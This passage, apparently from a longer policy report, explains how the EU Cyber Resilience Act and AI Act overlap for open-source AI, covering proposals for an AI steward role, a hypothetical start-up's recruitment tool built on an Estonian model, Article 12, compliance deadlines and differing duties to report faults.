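The two campaigns also involved different organisations, but this difference explains less than it might seem to because the software campaigners had not publicly asked for a steward role. Different parliamentary committees negotiated the two laws, and one may not have considered the other's solution.

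### Proposals for an AI steward

Two publications from 2026 make proposals that could lead to a steward category for AI. inno3 recommends extending the steward concept beyond the Cyber Resilience Act and creating a single "compliance passport" for the EU laws that affect open source. Baker asks the EU to properly fund the existing steward category and to appoint a body that would set conditions for public money and supply tested governance rules. Neither defines an AI steward or lists its duties, and no EU institution appears to have proposed one.

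The Cyber Resilience Act's steward role already covers some AI software. PyTorch, a free program that many developers use to train models, belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which can be its steward, just as other software can have a steward. Model weights are a harder case because the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights consists of numbers. Even if weights counted as software, a steward's policy would cover cybersecurity, not discrimination or dangerous advice.

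An AI steward could help a group of volunteers whose coordinator may otherwise be personally responsible for the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The steward could keep these documents after the group broke up, collect fault reports and answer questions from companies that use the model. But a company might hand a powerful model to a friendly foundation to escape stricter duties. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the systemic-risk duties with whoever trained the model.

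### When both laws apply to one product

A start-up might build a tool that ranks job applicants using an Estonian-language model from a research group in Tartu. If it sells the tool as a program that employers install, the start-up is the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act and the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. If it only runs the tool as an online service, the Cyber Resilience Act normally does not apply.

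Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act prevents some duplication. The start-up meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

- the tool meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements
- the start-up's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too
- its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of security that the AI Act demands

The start-up can combine its cybersecurity risk assessment with the one for the AI Act. It must still show separately that the tool is accurate and robust. The overall conformity assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, under which the start-up checks a recruitment tool's compliance itself.

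Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical are an exception. A facial-recognition camera system that controls entry to a building could be both an important product and a high-risk AI system. If the AI Act let its maker assess it internally, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure could still apply to its security, so that choosing the AI Act's procedure would not lower the level of checking.

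For a recruitment tool, duties under the two laws begin nine days apart in December 2027. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, the European standards body ETSI has released 17 draft standards for particular kinds of products for public comment, and the Initiative expects further standards on 30 October 2027. A start-up that waited for those later standards would have about six weeks before the second deadline.

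The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on overlap with the AI Act is older than the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission included a version of it in its September 2022 proposal, when its plans for AI concerned finished systems. The final version, Article 12, still mentions only high-risk systems, so it gives no guidance on how a company should treat a free model inside its product.

Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the start-up's risk assessment should consider data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. To investigate this properly, the start-up would need to know a good deal about that data, and the summary that the Tartu group has to publish may not be detailed enough.

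The laws also treat faults in free components differently. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the start-up must report a vulnerability in a free logging library to its maintainers. Under the AI Act, if it finds that certain words make the Estonian model favour an applicant, it must correct its own tool. It must tell the Tartu group only if the Cyber Resilience Act treats the model as a component and the fault as a vulnerability. The AI Act lets the start-up complain to the AI Office about a model's provider, but does not require it to send a correction to the people who could improve the model for everyone else.
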